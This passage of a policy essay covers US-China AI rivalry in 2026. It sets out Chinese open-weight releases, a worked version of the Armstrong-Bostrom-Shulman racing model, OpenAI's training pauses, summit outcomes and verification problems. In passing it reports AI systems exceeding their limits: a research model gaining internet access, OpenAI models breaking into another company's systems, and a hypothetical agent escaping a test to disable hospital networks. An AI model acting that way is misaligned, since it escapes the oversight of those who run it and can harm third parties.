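Moonshot gave up some capability that it could have published, which would surprise anyone who expected Chinese developers to release whatever they could. Z.ai had done the opposite with GLM-5.3 a few months earlier. Chinese developers may have no common policy on dangerous abilities, at least until Beijing imposes one. But attackers can choose the least restricted model, so Moonshot's restraint protects people only as long as nobody publishes an equally good model with fewer limits.

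### Why China might stay open

Beijing has strong reasons to let its companies continue. Trivium China notes that foreign customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough for many low-risk tasks, and that stopping new releases could badly damage China's competitiveness. Publishing weights also helps companies that are short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, because others can run the models on their own machines.

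Beijing also has a political reason not to keep its best models at home. At a Shanghai conference on July 17, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, Asia Times reported. China presents itself to them as the country that shares AI while America withholds it. If it kept its best models at home, these partners would have to rely on older ones.

Beijing could probably keep most of these benefits while withholding only a few models, since a customer service department does not need a model that can break into Chrome. The three tiers would allow this by leaving most models public and keeping the most dangerous ones in China. American officials should therefore not assume that a Chinese company will always publish a substitute for a withheld model, although continued monthly releases make one a reasonable expectation in the short term.

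Withholding models would not end the competition between the United States and China, and many American officials and executives argue that slowing down would give China the lead.

### Does slowing down hand China the lead?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which they wrote years before the present competition. Several developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Developer i has a capability c<sub>i</sub> and chooses a level of safety s<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1. Safety work takes effort away from the race, so the developer with the highest value of

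c<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>

wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s<sub>i</sub>. At a safety level of 1 there is no risk, and at 0 disaster is certain.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5. The leader wins if

0.8 − s<sub>1</sub> > 0.5 − s<sub>2</sub>, that is, if s<sub>1</sub> < s<sub>2</sub> + 0.3

The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to 0.3 higher than its rival's and still win. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader's safety level can be at most about 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

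Whether the rival would take such a risk depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, a developer gets a payoff of 1 for winning without a disaster, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if someone else wins without a disaster, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, developers don't care who wins, and at e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, here 0.3. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s<sub>1</sub>. If it cuts its own safety to just under s<sub>1</sub> − Δ, it wins and can expect almost s<sub>1</sub> − Δ. Cutting safety doesn't pay as long as

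s<sub>1</sub> − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s<sub>1</sub>, that is, as long as s<sub>1</sub> ≤ Δ/e

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, without tempting its rival to overtake it. The remaining chances of disaster are:

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 67% |

In the model, a larger lead makes the race safer, which supports chip controls, but more enmity makes it more dangerous. A policy can increase both the lead and the enmity. If the United States widened its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The benefit of a larger lead also depends on the assumption that the leader uses its advantage for safety. A leader that wanted to win by as much as possible would get no safer as its lead grew.

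Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two developers have an enmity of 1, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages a third. Developers take more risks when they know the race is close, and knowledge improves safety only when the lead is greater than 0.5. Adding developers also increases the danger. With five who don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, the safety level falls to 0.2.

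This is awkward for testers such as AISI and CAISI, because their reports show everyone how close the race is. But the reports also show defenders what to prepare for and developers how dangerous a model is. The mathematical model assumes that every developer already knows the risk at each level of safety, so nobody in it needs to find this out.

### Where the racing model fits badly

In the model, the race ends when someone wins. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, and a developer that loses a month can often catch up later. A fixed endpoint makes sense only if the first sufficiently powerful AI would give its owner a permanent advantage. Some people in the industry believe this, but nobody knows whether it is true or how close such a system is.

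The model also treats developers' capabilities as independent of one another, although Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. If American companies paused for three months, Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy or distill, so they would probably catch up by less than three months.

Safety work does not always slow development either. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Earlier safety work might have saved OpenAI the cost of training a model it could not sell.

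In the theoretical model, a trailing developer can't cause a disaster, but a real open model in third place can still help criminals break into a hospital's computers, and winning the race would not prevent that. The closest competitors are also often in the same country. OpenAI competes mainly with Anthropic and Google, and Washington could require all three to take the same precautions, so that none would lose ground. The argument about China would then apply only to their combined lead over Chinese developers.

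### The autumn dispute

The argument about slowing down became much more public in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit these companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In November Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

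Critics particularly objected to companies that warned about the race while taking part in it. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November said that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers also said Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments that February. The racing model predicts that a company in a close race will abandon such a promise. This doesn't excuse Anthropic, but it suggests that replacing one cautious company with another would change little unless their competitors also had to be careful.

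In the weeks before the September summit, President Trump said he was considering tighter AI controls but did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China," The Next Web reported. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). Those who fear China above all will see this as a reason to speed up. But if American companies can't keep their lead, it is also a reason to seek an agreement while they still have something to offer.

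OpenAI's two pauses are the best evidence of what a developer loses by slowing down briefly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

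Competitors kept releasing models. By Raschka's count of days, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the end of the first pause, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at about the same time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, three weeks after the second pause ended, and published the model's weights in November.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether, which is between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the American lead if that lead was three to five months. They set OpenAI back by at most that much relative to Chinese developers, because the first pause stopped only part of the company's training. Any setback is hard to see in OpenAI's later results. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI found roughly level with Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5.2, on its general index. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses, but it clearly remained competitive.

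This supports short pauses to fix a particular problem, but it has much less bearing on the long halt some campaigners want. If all American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the measured lead would be gone. Chinese developers might need longer than that to reach the present American level, because they would have fewer American models to learn from and have had less access to rented chips since November. But hardly any American official would rely on that, so a longer slowdown probably requires China to slow down too.

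### May: an agreement to talk

The two governments had barely discussed such an arrangement. Before 2026 they had held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes how the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticized American restrictions. Some Americans complained afterward that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier models.

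Geopolitechs credits Mythos with reviving the talks and gives plausible reasons for Washington's interest. If the United States made its companies wait for safety reviews, Chinese companies would catch up faster unless they had to wait too. And if it restricted access to its most dangerous models while China published similar ones, terrorists and criminals could use the Chinese ones.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Nobody signed anything on guardrails, which lends some support to the harsh headline of Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In July, officials were still planning the first round for September. By then, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, and the United States had imposed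 and then lifted its ban on foreign access to Fable.

### September: a channel for incidents

Trump lowered expectations before Xi arrived in Washington. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that he said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," and that China agreed. Bessent was more ambitious, and at talks in New York the weekend before, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

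The September summit produced the only wording on AI that both governments are known to have published. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
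| Emergencies | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The texts match in substance. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version does not use the term, so Beijing either understood the agreement differently or accepted the term only for American documents.

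Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for it or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, and it isn't obvious whether Washington would have to report such a case to Beijing if no Chinese system was affected.

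America's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reportedly said the summit brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The new AI safety channel restricts nothing, and neither country promised to test, delay or withhold any model. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

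An incident channel can be useful even between rivals who barely trust each other. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and caused an American hospital network to fail, officials who could quickly learn the cause might not mistake the failure for an attack. Rivals can also share news of an accident without revealing how close the race is, and that kind of knowledge increases the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

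### November: guardrails without a definition

On November 11 Bessent said the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September texts already described the dialogue as established, so his statement alone does not show that the promised November round took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its new limits on rented chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails," but that they had not discussed how to define them. On the same day, he told the leaders of other Pacific countries that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global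 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are a private understanding between the two governments or if they require very little.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." This is Xi's appeal, not a joint commitment. The account does not mention guardrails or record any reply from Trump.

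A day later Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." The first rule would cover a drone choosing its own target in the middle of a battle, while the second might cover only the decision to start the battle.

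Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions either. Xi's phrase about human control could include them, but it could equally refer to a chatbot. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was narrower than what Bessent described but much easier to understand.

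Ordered by how well the public record supports them, the results of the three meetings are:

| Result | Meeting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | September | Published texts from both governments |
| Start of talks on AI | May | News reports, and the talks that followed |
| Human role in military decisions | November | Bessent's description, in two different versions |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November | Trump's description, with no definition |

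### What could either side check?

Even a clear agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count nuclear missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but checking how dangerous a frontier model is would require examining its weights, its training data and perhaps its code. Geopolitechs writes that some Chinese experts fear joint tests would let American intelligence services collect secrets from Chinese companies, and that Beijing would probably refuse deep inspections. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. Without inspections, each side would mostly have to trust the other's claims.

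Some promises are easier to check than others. Each government knows whether the dialogue meets and whether the other side answers the incident channel, but not whether the other side reports everything. An agreement to keep certain models off the internet would be easy to monitor, because anyone can find a published model. Pre-release tests would produce reports that the two sides could exchange. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is perhaps the hardest to check, since a weapon may look the same from outside whether a person or a program gives the order, and a software update could replace the person with a program overnight.

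Open weights help with verification because they already let CAISI and AISI test most of the strongest Chinese models without asking Beijing. China can't do the same with Mythos. CAISI and AISI would lose this advantage if Beijing adopted the strictest tier of its experts' proposal.

Chinese distrust goes beyond inspections. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts suspect that Washington wants safety rules mainly to slow China down, and they doubt that an American promise would survive the next election. Some also worry that a deal between the two largest powers would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries. Whatever its merits, the American chip rule announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting is unlikely to have eased suspicion of Washington's motives.

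American experts who take part in unofficial talks have proposed cooperation that would not require either side to share its models. For example, the two countries could agree on how to test whether models help with biological weapons, or on what an AI agent may do without a person's permission. Some have suggested building a shutdown mechanism into every frontier model, but this would do little to control open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one could remove the mechanism.

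A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expected both sides to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
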